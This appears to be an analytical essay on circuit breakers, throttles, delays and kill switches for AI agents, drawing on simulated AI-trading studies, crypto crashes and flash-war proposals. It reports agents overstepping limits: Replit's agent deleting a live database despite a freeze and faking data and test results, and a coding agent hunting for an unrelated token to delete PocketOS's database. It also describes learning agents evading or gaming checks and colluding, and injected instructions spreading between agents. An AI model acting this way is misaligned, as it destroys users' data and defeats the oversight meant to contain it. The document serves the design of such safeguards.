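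A lottery may be fairer than an auction for medical appointments, but it favors people who enter more than once. If there are 500 entries for 50 places, someone with one entry has a 10% chance of getting a place, while someone with ten accounts has about a 65% chance of getting at least one. So a clinic has to limit entries per patient rather than per agent.

Batching can also reduce the disadvantage of running safety checks. If the first request wins, an operator whose agent spends ten seconds checking each booking will lose to one whose agent doesn't, and so has a strong reason to remove the check. With one-minute batches, the delay matters only when an appointment becomes available in the last ten seconds of a batch, which happens one time in six. With five-minute batches, it happens one time in 30.

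### Waiting before an irreversible act

An operator can delay an agent's requests to delete, publish or make large transfers. A company might hold a payment to a new supplier until the next working afternoon, or a press release for an hour. The length of the delay should depend on when people can respond, since a 24-hour hold that starts at 6 p.m. on Friday ends before anyone returns to the office.

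The system that times the delay should notify a person directly, since an agent may fail to pass on the message or may describe its own action wrongly. The system also has to store exactly what it will carry out, so that the agent can't replace a file after the reviewer has read it. Circumstances can change during the wait, so the system should check them again before acting. For example, someone may already have paid an invoice by another route.

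Operators also have to decide what happens if nobody responds. A time lock usually lets the action go ahead, which keeps work moving but means silence counts as approval. For wiping a database or publishing confidential material, it is safer for the request to expire unless someone approves it. That takes more staff time, so it makes sense for only a few actions.

Whether a wait is worth its cost depends on the chance *p* that the action is wrong, the chance *q* that the reviewer would catch the mistake in time, the loss *L* that this would prevent, and the cost *C* of waiting. On average, waiting pays if

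*p* × *q* × *L* > *C*

For a $200,000 transfer with a 1 in 1,000 chance of being wrong and a reviewer who catches half of all mistakes, waiting prevents an average loss of $100. At 4% interest, a day's delay costs about $22, so the company should wait unless late payment has other consequences. If the reviewer approves everything without looking, *q* is zero and the delay has no benefit.

### When waiting does harm

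During an attack on a computer network, delaying the defending agent can help the attacker, who doesn't wait for permission. Suppose malicious software is encrypting 100 files a second to hold them for ransom. If the defending agent has to wait ten minutes for permission to disconnect the infected machine, the company loses access to another 60,000 files.

The operator can avoid most of this by approving reversible defences beforehand. The agent could disconnect a machine, block an address or suspend a password immediately, and a person could review the decision afterwards. Wiping the machine or deleting an account would still have to wait, because once the machine is offline there is less urgency and the company may need the evidence.

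The actions an agent can take immediately need limits too. An attacker who can fake the signs of an infection could trick the agent into disconnecting the payroll system or a hospital's patient records. The operator should list the machines that the agent may never disconnect on its own and keep staff on call for them. For other machines, a block could end automatically after an hour unless someone renews it, as long as reconnecting the machine wouldn't let the attack resume.

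## Market checks tested on simulated AI traders

Researchers can rerun a simulated crash with one check removed, which they can't do with a real crash. In *Trading Agents or Market Crashers*, Wang and Saxena (2026) measured how three language models trade, filled a simulated market with agents that imitate that behavior, and switched checks on and off.

They had first reviewed 15 published designs for AI trading agents. No paper described a way to stop trading without waiting for the language model to respond, and none of the seven designs with released code enforced a loss or position limit outside the model. TradingAgents, the most widely used of these designs, took over four minutes to make a decision.

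### What three models did with a headline

Wang and Saxena tested gpt-5.6-luna, deepseek-v4-flash and gemini-3.5-flash on 108 market snapshots, giving each model every snapshot three times. The model managed 300 shares for an investor and had to reply with one order to buy, sell or hold. The snapshots covered nine recent price changes from −6% to +6%, three companies, and two positions (just bought, or already down 3%). Half also contained an unsourced report that the SEC was investigating the company's accounts.

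DeepSeek and Gemini sold every time they saw the report, and Luna sold 77% of the time. When they sold, they sold all or nearly all of the 300 shares. Changing the story to a resignation or a profit warning made little difference for DeepSeek and Luna, the two models tested on this.

The models differed more when given only prices. Luna never traded. DeepSeek sold in 89% of cases when the price had dropped 6% and the position was already losing money. Gemini often bought after a fall if it had just opened the position, but sometimes sold if the position was losing money.

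Wang and Saxena also tested the models on four hoaxes that had moved real share prices. All three models sold everything on a fake press release from 2000 that had cost the company Emulex $2.2 billion of market value in 16 minutes. But Luna held its shares in 318 of 324 decisions on two other hoaxes, a false report of an explosion at the Pentagon and a 2013 tweet from the Associated Press's hacked account about an attack on the White House. It usually explained that the news needed confirmation.

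Gemini sold in 28% of cases when the tweet named Barack Obama and in 96% when the tweet used "the President" instead. When Obama was named and Gemini did not sell, many of its replies identified the 2013 hack or called the tweet a hoax. The lower rate apparently came from recall of that incident, which would not help Gemini with a new hoax.

### A market with one share

The simulated market trades one share for an hour, in steps of one second. The share is always worth $100, so any lower price is a mistake. Value traders, who know this, buy 80 shares a second for every dollar the price is below $100. The price moves according to

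price change = *λ* × (shares bought − shares sold) + noise

where *λ* is $0.0004 per share in a calm market and rises up to fivefold when prices are volatile, as liquidity thins out. Selling 300 shares therefore lowers the price by 12 cents at first and by up to 60 cents in a panic.

Up to 800 agents, each holding 300 shares, trade in this market. To limit calls to the language models, the agents follow a table of the measured decisions. If DeepSeek sold in eight of nine answers in some situation, a DeepSeek agent in that situation sells with 89% probability. Each agent decides once every 240 seconds, about as often as TradingAgents could, and the agents' decisions are staggered.

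Ten minutes into the hour, one of three shocks begins. The first is the fake SEC report, which lowers the price by only 0.1% without agents. The second is a program that sells 120,000 shares over ten minutes. In the third, a program separate from the agents sells 220,000 shares in five minutes, causing a crash about the size of the one in 2010.

A hand calculation gives nearly the same price falls as the simulation for both sell programs. The price stops falling when value traders buy as fast as the program sells. If the program sells *S* shares a second, that happens when the price is *S*/80 dollars below $100. The smaller program sells 200 shares a second, so the price should fall by $2.50. The larger one sells 733, so the price should fall by $9.17. The simulation produced falls of 2.6% and 9.2%.

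The speed of selling therefore matters more than the total. Together, 400 agents own 120,000 shares, the same number that the smaller program sells. But if they all react to a headline, they sell within about four minutes instead of ten. Selling evenly over that time would push the price down by about $6. The price fell by more than 9%, probably because the agents' orders arrive in lumps of 300 shares while liquidity is thinning.

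### Crashes with 400 agents

Wang and Saxena define a flash crash as a fall of at least 5%. With 400 agents, the fake headline caused a flash crash in every run, whichever model the agents followed. The agents' investors lost 5.2% of their holdings compared with keeping the shares. Someone who had bet on a fall before posting the headline would have made money without hacking any agents.

The table gives the average deepest fall, in percent, with 400 agents that follow DeepSeek's decisions.

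| Checks | Fake headline | Sell program | Outside crash |
|---|---|---|---|
| No agents in the market | 0.1 | 2.6 | 9.2 |
| Agents without checks | 9.6 | 6.7 | 17.3 |
| Limit up-limit down | 8.2 | 6.7 | 12.9 |
| Second source for news | 0.1 | 6.7 | 17.3 |
| Loss limits | 3.6 | 3.3 | 9.2 |
| Ten-minute freeze | 1.1 | 2.6 | 9.2 |
| Freeze and loss limits | 1.1 | 2.6 | 9.2 |

DeepSeek's agents nearly doubled the outside crash because they sold as the price fell. Gemini's made it slightly worse, at 10.8%, and Luna's had no effect because they ignored prices. When DeepSeek's agents decided every 60 seconds instead of every 240, they deepened the crash to 35.9% because more of their selling arrived while the price was still falling.

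The freeze stops the agents from placing orders for ten minutes when the price drops within one minute by three times the standard deviation of one-minute price changes in a calm market. An ordinary program applies this rule, so the freeze doesn't have to wait for the language model. The loss limits stop an agent from trading once it has lost 3% of the value of a full position, and cap its holding at 300 shares.

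Both checks restrict only the agents, so the outside crash still took the price down 9.2%, but the agents no longer made it worse. With loss limits alone, 6% of the headline runs still crashed, because agents could sell on the headline before they had lost anything. The freeze closed this gap by blocking most of the agents' orders after the first few had moved the price.

Requiring a second source removed the effect of the fake headline, but did not stop agents that sold because of prices. The check also works only if the second source is independent. When it failed for half of the 400 agents, for example because another outlet had copied the story, the market crashed in 88% of headline runs. With the freeze and loss limits added, the market did not crash in any of these runs.

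### Why the exchange's own pause did not start

Limit up-limit down did not start a trading pause in any of the 300 headline runs with 200 or 400 agents. The agents' orders arrived over about four minutes, so the band moved down with the price. A fall of 8% in four minutes is about 2% a minute, the borderline speed for a 5% band. The band probably blocked a few trades, since the fall was a little smaller than without it, but the price never stayed at the edge long enough to start a pause.

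In the outside crash the price fell faster, and trading paused twice per run on average. The agents still deepened the fall to 12.9%.

The exact figure of zero in 300 may not hold on a real exchange. The simulation leaves out the updating lag that makes the real band a little stricter. But Wang and Saxena say their market is about as deep as the market for a thinly traded share. Many such shares have a 10% band, which this fall would have been even less likely to reach.

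The freeze works better largely because it is much more sensitive. The random noise in the simulation has a standard deviation of one cent a second, so the trigger for the freeze is at most about 23 cents a minute, or 0.23% of the price. An exchange could hardly stop everyone from trading in a share over a move that small, but a broker can freeze AI agents because other traders carry on and the investors lose only ten minutes of trading.

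### Stop the agent or sell its shares?

A loss limit can either stop an agent from trading or sell what it holds, as a stop-loss order does. In the simulation, the price fell by more than half in 400 of 450 runs when Wang and Saxena replaced the 3% limit with a stop-loss at the same level, even though a stop-loss seems safer because it gets the investor out of a falling share.

If the price reaches $97 and ten agents' stop-losses sell 3,000 shares, the price falls another $1.20 even at the calm rate, which sets off more stop-losses. If all 400 agents sold in the same second, the price would fall by $48 before value traders could respond, and by more if liquidity had thinned. Stop orders in the E-mini set each other off in the same way on 6 May 2010, on a much smaller scale.

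The 50 runs that didn't collapse fit this explanation. There were probably 50 runs for each combination of three models and three shocks, and in one combination Luna's agents faced the smaller sell program. Those agents don't sell in response to prices, and the program alone lowers the price by only 2.6%, so the fall wouldn't have reached the 3% threshold that triggers the stop-losses.

With the freeze added, the outside crash still caused a collapse in all 150 runs, because the stop-losses used the broker's prices and bypassed the freeze. An operator who adds a freeze therefore has to decide whether it also applies to automatic sales meant to protect the customer.

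A stop-loss can still be sensible for one investor whose sale is too small to move the price. It becomes dangerous when many agents use the same rule, and an investor cannot see how many others do. A broker can see how many of its own customers' agents use it, and could stagger their sales or stop the agents and let each customer decide whether to sell.

Stopping an agent could leave its owner stuck with a falling share. Wang and Saxena tested this with true bad news that lowered the share's real value by 8%. Without the checks, the agents pushed the price 9.6% to 11.1% below its new value, and their investors ended up 4.2 to 5.9 percentage points worse off than if they had kept their shares. With the freeze and loss limits, the price ended within 0.1% of the new value.

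This result depends on the price settling at a new value after one piece of news. If a company were sliding into bankruptcy over several weeks, an investor whose agent had stopped at a 3% loss might do much better by selling. Someone who had borrowed to buy the shares might also have to sell, whatever the agent did. So stopping the agent makes sense as a first response, but a person needs to be told promptly so they can decide what to do with the shares.

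### Freezes in calm hours

A sensitive trigger also goes off when nothing is wrong. In an hour without a shock, the freeze stopped DeepSeek's 400 agents 0.6 times on average and Gemini's 2.4 times. Each freeze lasted ten minutes, so Gemini's agents were frozen for about 24 minutes of the hour.

The agents caused these false halts themselves. One sale of 300 shares moves the price by 12 cents, so two sales close together could reach the trigger. Gemini's agents trade more in calm markets because they buy after small falls, while Luna's don't trade without news.

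Raising the trigger from three standard deviations to five cut false halts to 0.2 an hour for DeepSeek and 1.5 for Gemini. The higher trigger gave slightly weaker protection, but together with the loss limits it kept every fall within 1.5 percentage points of what it would have been without agents. The change seems worthwhile for DeepSeek. For Gemini, a false halt every 40 minutes would still annoy customers, who might press the operator to raise the trigger further.

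A real market would probably produce more false halts at the same setting, because real share prices jump more often than the simulation's Gaussian noise, in which large moves are very rare. A broker would need to set the trigger from each share's own history and check how often it would have gone off.

### How much depends on the design

The strongest reason for caution is that the agents are nearly identical. They hold the same number of shares, follow the same model and take the same time to decide. Wang and Saxena varied these conditions one at a time, and timing mattered most. When each agent had its own interval of 60 to 600 seconds between decisions, the headline crashed the market in only 13% of runs with 400 agents, but in 97% of runs with 600 agents.

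Other differences raised the number of agents needed for a crash but didn't prevent one. When agents split each sale into four equal parts, 200 of them no longer crashed the market, but 400 did in every run. When the agents acted for five kinds of investor, such as a retiree or a day trader, headline crashes with 200 DeepSeek agents fell to 4% of runs, but 400 agents still crashed the market every time.

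It also takes more agents to crash a deeper market. In a market five times as deep, 1,500 agents caused a crash in every headline run. That is about 1% of the agentic trading accounts that Robinhood reported in September 2026, though all 1,500 would have to trade the same share and follow the same model's decisions. The simulation shows that a plausible number of agents could cause a crash, but not how likely a crash is.

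The table of measured decisions seems to be a smaller weakness. In one test, the Luna model instead of the table made each agent's decision during the ten minutes after the headline, using the prices that the agents' own trades produced. With 200 agents, the market crashed in nine of ten runs, the same as with the table.

The checks had advantages they wouldn't have in practice. Wang and Saxena chose both the checks and the market, and the share's value is fixed at $100, so waiting is nearly always right. The value traders also never leave the market. In 2010 many buyers did, and a freeze on AI agents would not have brought them back. Halving the number of value traders made every price shock deeper, but the freeze and loss limits still removed the agents' contribution to within about one percentage point.

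Incomplete coverage could be a bigger problem. If one broker froze its agents and five others didn't, the price could still crash while the frozen agents were unable to trade. A freeze across all brokers would require either a common rule or a signal from the exchange.

### Herding and Project Logos

Herding means that many traders buy or sell the same thing at the same time. They may copy each other or just react alike to the same news. *Evolution of Market Microstructure in the Age of AI* (2026), a review of research on how trading works, explains why this matters for market design: a market of naive traders can reach sensible prices, but only if their mistakes are independent. AI agents trained on similar data, or running the same model, may make the same mistakes.

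The simulation suggests that using several models would help in some crashes but not others. With a mixture of all three models, 400 agents deepened the outside crash to 12.8%, compared with 17.3% for DeepSeek alone, because the models respond differently to prices. But the fake headline still crashed the market in every run, because all three models sell on bad news. Before relying on a mixture, an operator would have to test whether the models respond differently in the kind of crash it is worried about.

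The joint central-bank simulations that Breeden mentioned in June address the same question. The Bank for International Settlements (BIS) announcement, *Project Logos* (2026), describes a simulated market in which language models act as portfolio managers, deciding how to divide money among investments. The project will compare the models with managers that follow fixed rules under the same conditions, and examine what makes their decisions more or less alike.

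According to the BIS poster for the project, the researchers also plan to examine whether agents amplify stress and explore ways to change their behaviour. This could allow people who didn't design the market checks to test them. So far BIS has announced plans but no findings. The project focuses on dividing up a portfolio rather than on minute-by-minute trading like Wang and Saxena's, so its results may apply more to slow herding over days or weeks than to flash crashes.

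The Bank of England's Financial Policy Committee said in April that firms had yet to use advanced AI, such as agents, in ways that threaten the whole financial system. It warned that this could change quickly (Bruce, 2026, *Bank of England Says It Is Testing AI Risks to Financial System*).

### Learning to collude through prices

Herding agents act alike without trying to influence each other. Agents that learn from their own profits can go further and collude, without exchanging messages or being told to cooperate. *AI-Powered Trading, Algorithmic Collusion, and Price Efficiency* (Dou, Goldstein and Ji, 2025) demonstrated this in simulated markets.

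In an illustrative market where every 100 shares bought raises the price by $1, two traders know that a share priced at $100 is really worth $112. If each buys 400 shares, the price rises to $108 and each makes $1,600. If they collude by each buying only 300, the price rises to $106 and each makes $1,800. But either could then cheat by buying 400, making $2,000 while the other makes $1,500, so collusion lasts only if cheating reduces the cheater's later profits.

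Traders can use the price to detect and punish cheating. If both traders hold back, the price should reach $106. A price of $107 suggests that someone cheated, and the other trader can respond by buying aggressively for a while, which reduces profits for both. Economists call this a price-trigger strategy. It works only if prices reveal what others did. If random trades by other people regularly move the price by $5, a trader can't tell whether an extra dollar came from cheating.

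Dou and colleagues replaced the informed traders with programs that use Q-learning, a simple form of learning by trial and error. Each program keeps an estimate, called a Q-value, of how profitable each action is in each situation. The situation consists of the last price, the asset's previous value and its current value. After each trade the program updates one estimate:

new *Q* = (1 − *α*) × old *Q* + *α* × (profit + *ρ* × best *Q* in the next situation)

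Here *α* is the weight given to the latest experience and *ρ* is the weight given to future profits. The program usually picks the action with the highest estimate but sometimes tries one at random, which it does less often over time.

At first, the programs learn to trade aggressively because this works well against opponents that act at random. Once they all do it, their profits shrink. Through occasional experiments, they then learn that holding back earns more after a moderate price move. When they all hold back, the price again moves moderately, so the pattern sustains itself. After a large price move, each program still rates aggressive trading as best, so they all do it, which acts as an unplanned punishment.

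When prices are too noisy for this, the programs can still make excessive profits because of a flaw in how they learn. An aggressive trade can lose a lot through bad luck, and the program then avoids that action, so it never corrects its low estimate of the action's value. After good luck, it repeats the action and corrects its estimate. Over time the programs abandon aggressive trading, and all of them benefit from the reduced competition. Both routes to excessive profits make the market less liquid and its prices less informative.

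In *AI Trading in Financial Markets*, Goldstein describes a follow-up with programs that can also plan ahead. The programs learned to push a price up together after good news and then sell gradually, at the expense of traders who follow trends. This behavior makes prices more volatile, so it is closer to the problem that halts and price bands address.

These programs are much simpler than language models, and in the main experiments they were all identical. In a March 2025 draft, Dou and colleagues call the work a proof of concept and say that identical programs make collusion easier but aren't necessary for it. The results show that programs can learn to coordinate through prices, but not that trading firms' programs already do. Regulators would find this coordination hard to detect because they usually look for evidence of communication or intent, and it involves neither.

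The market checks described so far would do little about steady collusion. Traders who collude by holding back send fewer and smaller orders, so they stay within every limit, and the price moves less than it should.

Learning agents might also adapt to the checks themselves. This is an inference, because the collusion experiments had no trading halts and Wang and Saxena's agents followed fixed decisions. But a program that has learned to behave differently once the price passes a certain level could probably also learn what happens at a halt's trigger. It might sell just before the trigger, as in the magnet effect, or spread out its sales to avoid reaching it. It might even push the price past the trigger if a pause would hurt its competitors more than itself.

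An AI trader would learn faster if it met the check more often. Market-wide halts are so rare that a program could hardly learn about them from live trading, although it could practise in a simulation. A freeze that goes off twice an hour would give it hundreds of examples within weeks. Frequent false halts would therefore waste trading time and also show the agents where the trigger is.

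## The argument from markets to AI agents, premise by premise

Wang and Saxena's freeze and loss limits worked in a setting that suits such checks unusually well. Prices showed the damage within seconds, and every agent traded through a broker that could block it. Anyone who expects the same checks to work on agents that run servers or send payments is assuming that similar conditions hold there. That argument has seven premises:

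1. Harm builds up over many actions.
2. Some measurable signal shows the harm in time to limit it.
3. Every action passes a control point.
4. Pausing is safe.
5. People can undo, or pay for, whatever harm gets through.
6. The agents don't adapt to defeat the check.
7. Someone has authority over every participant.

If one premise is false, some checks are ruled out but others remain usable. A throttle is useful only if harm builds up, but it doesn't need a signal. A halt for all participants requires a signal, a safe pause and authority over them, but it doesn't require knowing which agent is at fault.

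### Harm from a single action

Knight Capital lost $460 million over about 4 million trades, so a stop at almost any moment would have saved money, but an agent with access to live data can do all its damage with one command.

In July 2025 Jason Lemkin, who runs a community for software entrepreneurs, was building an app with Replit's AI coding agent. He had declared a freeze and told the agent not to change anything without permission. The agent deleted the live database anyway, according to The Register's *Vibe coding service Replit deleted user's production database, faked data* (2025). Fortune (2025) reported that the database held records on more than 1,200 executives and over 1,190 companies.

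PocketOS, which makes software for car rental companies, suffered a similar loss on 24 April 2026. A coding agent running Claude Opus 4.6 was working in a test environment when its login details didn't match. It searched for others, found an access token in an unrelated file, and used it to send one command to Railway, the cloud company that stored PocketOS's data. The command deleted the live database and the backups stored beside it. PocketOS's founder, Jer Crane, wrote in *An AI Agent Just Destroyed Our Production Data* that the deletion took nine seconds.

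A throttle of one deletion a minute would have allowed this deletion, and nobody could have pressed a kill switch in time. The rate of action hardly matters in the formula for harm before the stop if a single action can destroy everything.

Engineers can often reduce the damage a single action does, though. SFist (2025) reported that after Lemkin's loss, Replit's chief executive promised to separate development databases from live ones. Railway (2026) announced on 1 May that customers could now undo such deletions for 48 hours, so a deletion becomes permanent only if nobody notices it for two days. The premise is therefore often false for software as companies first build it, but they can make it roughly true for stored data, though not for a secret that an agent has published.

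### A signal in time

Markets have prices, which change with every trade. Harm is harder to measure in most other work. *Useful Is Not Governable*, an essay by meelod, gives two examples: a biased hiring screen and a bad decision about someone's benefits. The harm is slow and spread over many people, and there is no price band to trigger a halt.

Even in markets, the signal may arrive with the harm instead of before it. *Where does the criticality live?* (2026) looked for early warnings of seven waves of forced selling in cryptocurrency contracts, the largest on 10 October 2025. It tested two signs that a system is close to a tipping point. Near that point, the system recovers slowly from small disturbances, so measurements of it should vary more and each should resemble the previous one more closely.

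In October 2025 the variance of prices jumped only as the crash happened. The correlation between successive prices increased significantly in 4 of 39 versions of the test, compared with 29 for the flow of orders for immediate trade and 23 for the total value of open contracts. Those two measures look more promising, but the warning signs differed from one crash to the next, so an operator who chose a trigger by studying one crash could easily miss another.

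AI agents can also corrupt the signal a monitor relies on. Before the deletion, Lemkin had complained that Replit's agent was hiding bugs by inventing data and falsely reporting test results. A monitor that relied on those reports would have shown a healthy system.

Software operators, however, can recognise some dangerous actions by their form, which exchanges can't do because a mistaken order to sell shares looks like any other order. A command to delete a live database is rare and easy to recognise, so a simple rule can hold it for approval before it runs. Such a rule doesn't help with the benefits decision, because a wrong refusal looks just like a right one. In that case, people need appeals and regular audits more than a circuit breaker.

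### A second way in

Every E-mini trade passes through one matching engine, but Railway's deletions did not all pass through one check. Customers who deleted data through its website had 48 hours to change their minds. The PocketOS agent used the API, the interface that programs use. Railway's Mahmoud Abdelwahab explains in *Your AI wants to nuke your database. Guardrails fix that* that the same command ran immediately if it came through the API.

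The two companies disagree about whether Railway offered tokens with narrower permissions. Crane had created the token to manage web addresses and had no idea it could also delete the company's data. He wrote that Railway offered no narrower kind. Abdelwahab says that it did, but admits that Railway's website didn't make the choice obvious.

The remedy is to put the check in the service that carries out the action, so that it applies to every request, whichever interface the request comes through. Railway did this when it extended the 48-hour delay to the API. The delay now applies whether a person clicks a button or an agent uses a token it should not have found.

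According to Railway's documentation, another of its safeguards is a file-deletion command that won't run when an AI agent calls it. This check depends on recognising the agent, so it could fail if the agent looked like a person or used a different tool. It's a reasonable extra layer, but a delay is more robust because it doesn't depend on who sent the command.

### Pausing people but not programs

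A trading halt stops everyone at once, but a pause that stops only some participants can be worse than no pause, as traders found in the cryptocurrency crash of 10 October 2025.

Many customers had bought with borrowed money. When their collateral lost too much value, the exchanges' programs automatically sold their positions. Several exchanges had outages during the same minutes. In *Anatomy of a crypto meltdown*, White describes customers who couldn't add collateral and had to watch the exchange sell their positions. The outages had, in effect, paused the customers while the selling programs kept running.

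An emergency measure called auto-deleveraging caused further trouble. If losing traders can't cover their losses and the exchange's insurance fund isn't enough, the exchange closes profitable positions on the other side. Suppose a trader owns $10 million of coins and hedges them with a $10 million bet that their price will fall. The price drops 20%, so the coins lose $2 million and the bet gains $2 million. If the exchange then closes the bet and the coins lose another $2 million, the trader has no gain to offset that second loss.

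The exchange Hyperliquid closed about $2 billion of positions this way that day, concentrated in a five-minute window, according to *Risk-Based Auto-Deleveraging* (2026). Jaupi's *Crypto Derivatives Market Reset After Oct. 10 Crash* reports that another exchange, BitMEX, blamed the measure for a feedback loop that hurt the market makers who supply liquidity. But the measure kept exchanges solvent, and FTI Consulting's *The Crypto Crash of October 2025* (2025) points out that an outright default would have been worse for them.

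An operator who pauses an agent also has to pause whatever keeps running against the agent's owner, such as a payment deadline or an automatic penalty, or have a person take over the task. Pausing the other side is possible when it is a supplier who will agree to wait, but not when it is an attacker.

### Undoing the harm or paying for it

In 2010 the stock exchanges could cancel the worst trades. Recovery from the deletions also went better than the victims first expected. Replit's agent told Lemkin that restoring the database was impossible, but it worked when he tried. Crane restored a three-month-old backup and began rebuilding the missing bookings from payment records, calendars and emails. Tom's Hardware confirmed that Railway, which keeps separate backups at another site, later recovered the data.

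TechRepublic's *AI Agent Reportedly Deletes Company's Entire Database, Admits to Violating Guardrails* describes another case, in which an agent deleted the live database of the education site DataTalks.Club while trying to remove duplicates it had created by mistake. Amazon's cloud service restored the data within 24 hours. The owner then added backups, daily tests that they could be restored, and protection against deletion, but did not change the agent.

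Three recoveries can't show how often lost data is recovered. On 13 April, eleven days before the PocketOS deletion, another Railway customer asked for help after losing a volume. An employee replied in the forum thread, *Postgress volume lost*, that a deletion through the API was immediate and permanent. The thread doesn't mention an AI agent.

Restoring data doesn't recover the time lost while it was unavailable. OECD's *AI Coding Agent Deletes PocketOS Production Database and Backups in 9 Seconds* (2026) records a 30-hour outage. On Saturday morning, customers arrived to collect rental cars from companies that had no record of them.

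Compensation requires someone with enough money to pay it and a harm that money can repair, unlike a death or a leak of medical records. After the October 2025 crash, Binance, the largest cryptocurrency exchange, announced $283 million in compensation for a pricing failure. *Cryptoasset service providers as financial intermediaries* (Garcia Ocampo, Goodrich and Lovicu, 2026) cites reports that customers lost $600 million because of that failure.

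For that kind of harm, the better approach is to delay when an action becomes final. Crane alerted Railway's chief executive within ten minutes of the deletion, so even a one-hour waiting period might have saved the data.

### Agents that find another route

Traders sell early when they expect a halt, and trading programs can learn to behave differently beyond a certain price. AI agents can also get round a check without aiming to defeat it. A program that searches for ways to finish a task may handle a refusal like any other obstacle. When the PocketOS agent met an obstacle, it looked for credentials that worked.

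Adaptation weakens triggers and alarms more than fixed caps, provided that the agent can't get around the caps. Suppose an alarm goes off when an agent deletes ten files in an hour. An agent that has learned to delete only nine an hour never sets it off and can delete 216 files a day. If the operator instead caps deletions at 20 a day, the agent can learn exactly where the cap is and still delete only 20.

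An operator can look for other routes by giving an agent a task in a copy of the system, blocking the obvious way to do it, and seeing what it tries. The operator should repeat this whenever the model changes, because a more capable agent may find a route the old one missed.

### Markets without a common halt

US regulators can order every stock exchange to stop trading at the same moment, but nobody could do that for cryptocurrencies on 10 October 2025. At 4:50 p.m. that Friday, after US stock markets had closed, President Trump threatened China with an additional 100% tariff. Cryptocurrency prices fell sharply within half an hour, and exchanges forcibly closed at least $19 billion of positions. The true total is unknown because exchanges limit how many of these closures they report per second, whereas investigators of the Flash Crash could examine every E-mini trade.

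*Autodeleveraging* (2025) notes that several exchanges resorted to auto-deleveraging at the same time. They had no shared rule for pausing, so an exchange that halted alone would have trapped its customers while prices kept falling elsewhere.

Besides lacking a common halt with other exchanges, Binance valued customers' collateral only at its own price. USDe, a token designed to be worth $1, fell to about 65 cents on Binance but stayed much closer to $1 elsewhere. A million USDe pledged against an $800,000 loan would suddenly have been valued at $650,000, and Binance would have sold it. Binance could have avoided this by checking prices on other exchanges, which it didn't need anyone's permission to do. FTI Consulting reports that several large exchanges have since announced steps toward such checks.

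Agents that buy goods could cause a similar problem. In an interview with IT Brew, Peter Atanasoff, managing director of Scratch Marketing and Media, imagined retailers' agents responding to a tariff announcement by ordering a year's stock from whichever supplier is cheapest. Prices would surge, and ordinary wholesale markets have no circuit breakers. Each online marketplace could limit orders on its own site, but the agents could then order elsewhere.

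### "Flash war" and agreed pauses

In a flash war, automated weapons on opposing sides would respond to each other so quickly that the fighting would escalate before people could intervene. In Foreign Policy (2018), Paul Scharre, who led the team that wrote the Pentagon's first policy on autonomous weapons, compared this to a flash crash and wrote that battlefields have no equivalent of the market's circuit breakers.

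Scharre later told the 80,000 Hours podcast that there is no way to "call timeout" in a war and that competition makes the problem worse. If one side's machines decide faster, even if badly, the other side comes under pressure to remove people from its own decisions. Scharre expected fighting at that speed along a whole front to be several decades away. Today's automated defences are much narrower, such as the systems warships use against incoming missiles.

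Two researchers and a US Army officer make the most direct proposal for a military pause. In *Preventing a flash war*, from the Center for Ethics and the Rule of Law, Kyle Brown, Julian Gould and Jesse Hamilton acknowledge that a market halt depends on central control, which a battlefield lacks. They suggest replacing central control with a treaty under which every country would build the same circuit breaker into its autonomous weapons and its AI systems for planning attacks. If a measure of escalation rose too fast, the systems on all sides would pause or scale back their attacks while continuing surveillance. The measure would combine the number of combatants, the number of fronts and the variety of weapons in use.

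Keeping surveillance on is sensible because each side could see whether the other had stopped. The proposal also makes false alarms much less dangerous, since they would pause weapons rather than launch them. One such alarm came in 1983, when a Soviet warning system reported five American missiles and the duty officer, Stanislav Petrov, correctly judged the report false.

Trust is harder to arrange. Let *q* be the chance that the enemy also stops, *G* the benefit if both sides stop, and *L* the loss if only one's own side does. Stopping is better than fighting on only if

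*q* > *L* / (*G* + *L*)

If the harm from pausing while the enemy doesn't is nine times the benefit of a shared pause, a country has to be more than 90% sure that the enemy will comply before a pause is worthwhile. Brown, Gould and Hamilton cite the chemical weapons treaty as a precedent, but software is harder to verify than chemical stockpiles, which inspectors can count, because a country could change a weapon's software an hour after the inspection.

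They also admit that an aggressor might gain ground while staying below the trigger, and they propose a measure that includes subtler attacks and lets defenders respond in proportion. An enemy could also fake an escalation to pause the defences just before attacking. Agreed pauses therefore look most practical before a war, for example between rival drone patrols, because neither side loses much by stopping for ten minutes. The authors recommend simulating escalation first, which would be a cheap way to test whether any measure distinguishes escalation from ordinary activity.

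### Five kinds of work compared

| Premise | Securities trading | Consumer payments | Software operations | Network defence | Weapons |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Harm builds up | Mostly | Mostly | If engineers limit each action | Partly | No |
| Signal in time | Mostly | Partly | For some actions | Partly | Rarely |
| Control point | Yes | Yes | If engineers build one | Partly | Within one force |
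| Safe pause | Mostly | For one agent | Between steps | Rarely | Only if both sides stop |
| Undo or pay | Mostly | Mostly | With separate backups | Partly | No |
| No adaptation | Partly | No, thieves adapt | Partly | No, attackers adapt | No, enemies adapt |
| Authority over all | Yes | Mostly | Within one company | Not over attackers | No |
| **Usable checks** | All | Limits, holds, kill switches | Narrow permissions, undo periods, kill switches | Caps, blocks that expire | Limits set before launch, human approval |

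These are judgments about typical cases. A pension payment and a card purchase differ, and so do a test server and a hospital's records.

Consumer payments come closest to securities trading. Wang and Saxena, who rated how dangerous a hijacked agent would be in seven fields, note that every payer, human or agent, already faces transaction limits, identity checks and fraud scoring. But a halt on all payments would leave people unable to buy food, so a bank should pause individual agents instead. Many banks may not be ready to do so. Wang and Saxena cite a survey in which 72% of US banks lacked either kill switches for AI models or procedures for reporting their failures.

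In software operations, whether the premises hold depends most on how engineers build the systems. Almost none hold when one token grants access to everything and backups are stored beside the data, but most do when tokens are narrow, there is a 48-hour undo period and backups are stored elsewhere. Companies largely control these choices, so the lessons from markets can probably do the most good in software.

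In network defence, a general pause helps the attacker, but caps can still slow an attack that spreads between agents. Suppose a compromised agent posts hidden instructions in a channel that ten other agents read. The attack grows if each compromised agent compromises more than one other on average, so with ten readers a success rate above 10% is enough. Wang and Saxena calculate that, with ten readers, even the model that best resisted such instructions in one benchmark would allow an outbreak. With a cap of five readers per message, the attack would need a success rate above 20%.

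Most of the premises do not hold for weapons, and the usable checks are mainly limits that commanders set in advance on where a weapon may go, how long it may operate, and what kinds of target it may attack. A military can also build kill switches for its own weapons, but these do not stop the other side's, and they may be too slow to stop its own. In 2003, Patriot air defence systems were involved in several friendly-fire incidents.

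### Does it take a disaster?

A sceptic could accept all of this and still doubt that anyone will act in time, since changing the rules after an extreme event helps only if the first event is survivable. Exchanges adopted halts after the 1987 crash and price bands after 2010, then had to repair the bands after August 2015. Jay Woods, a former floor governor of the New York Stock Exchange, told IT Brew that after each extreme event "the rules will change" to prevent a repeat.

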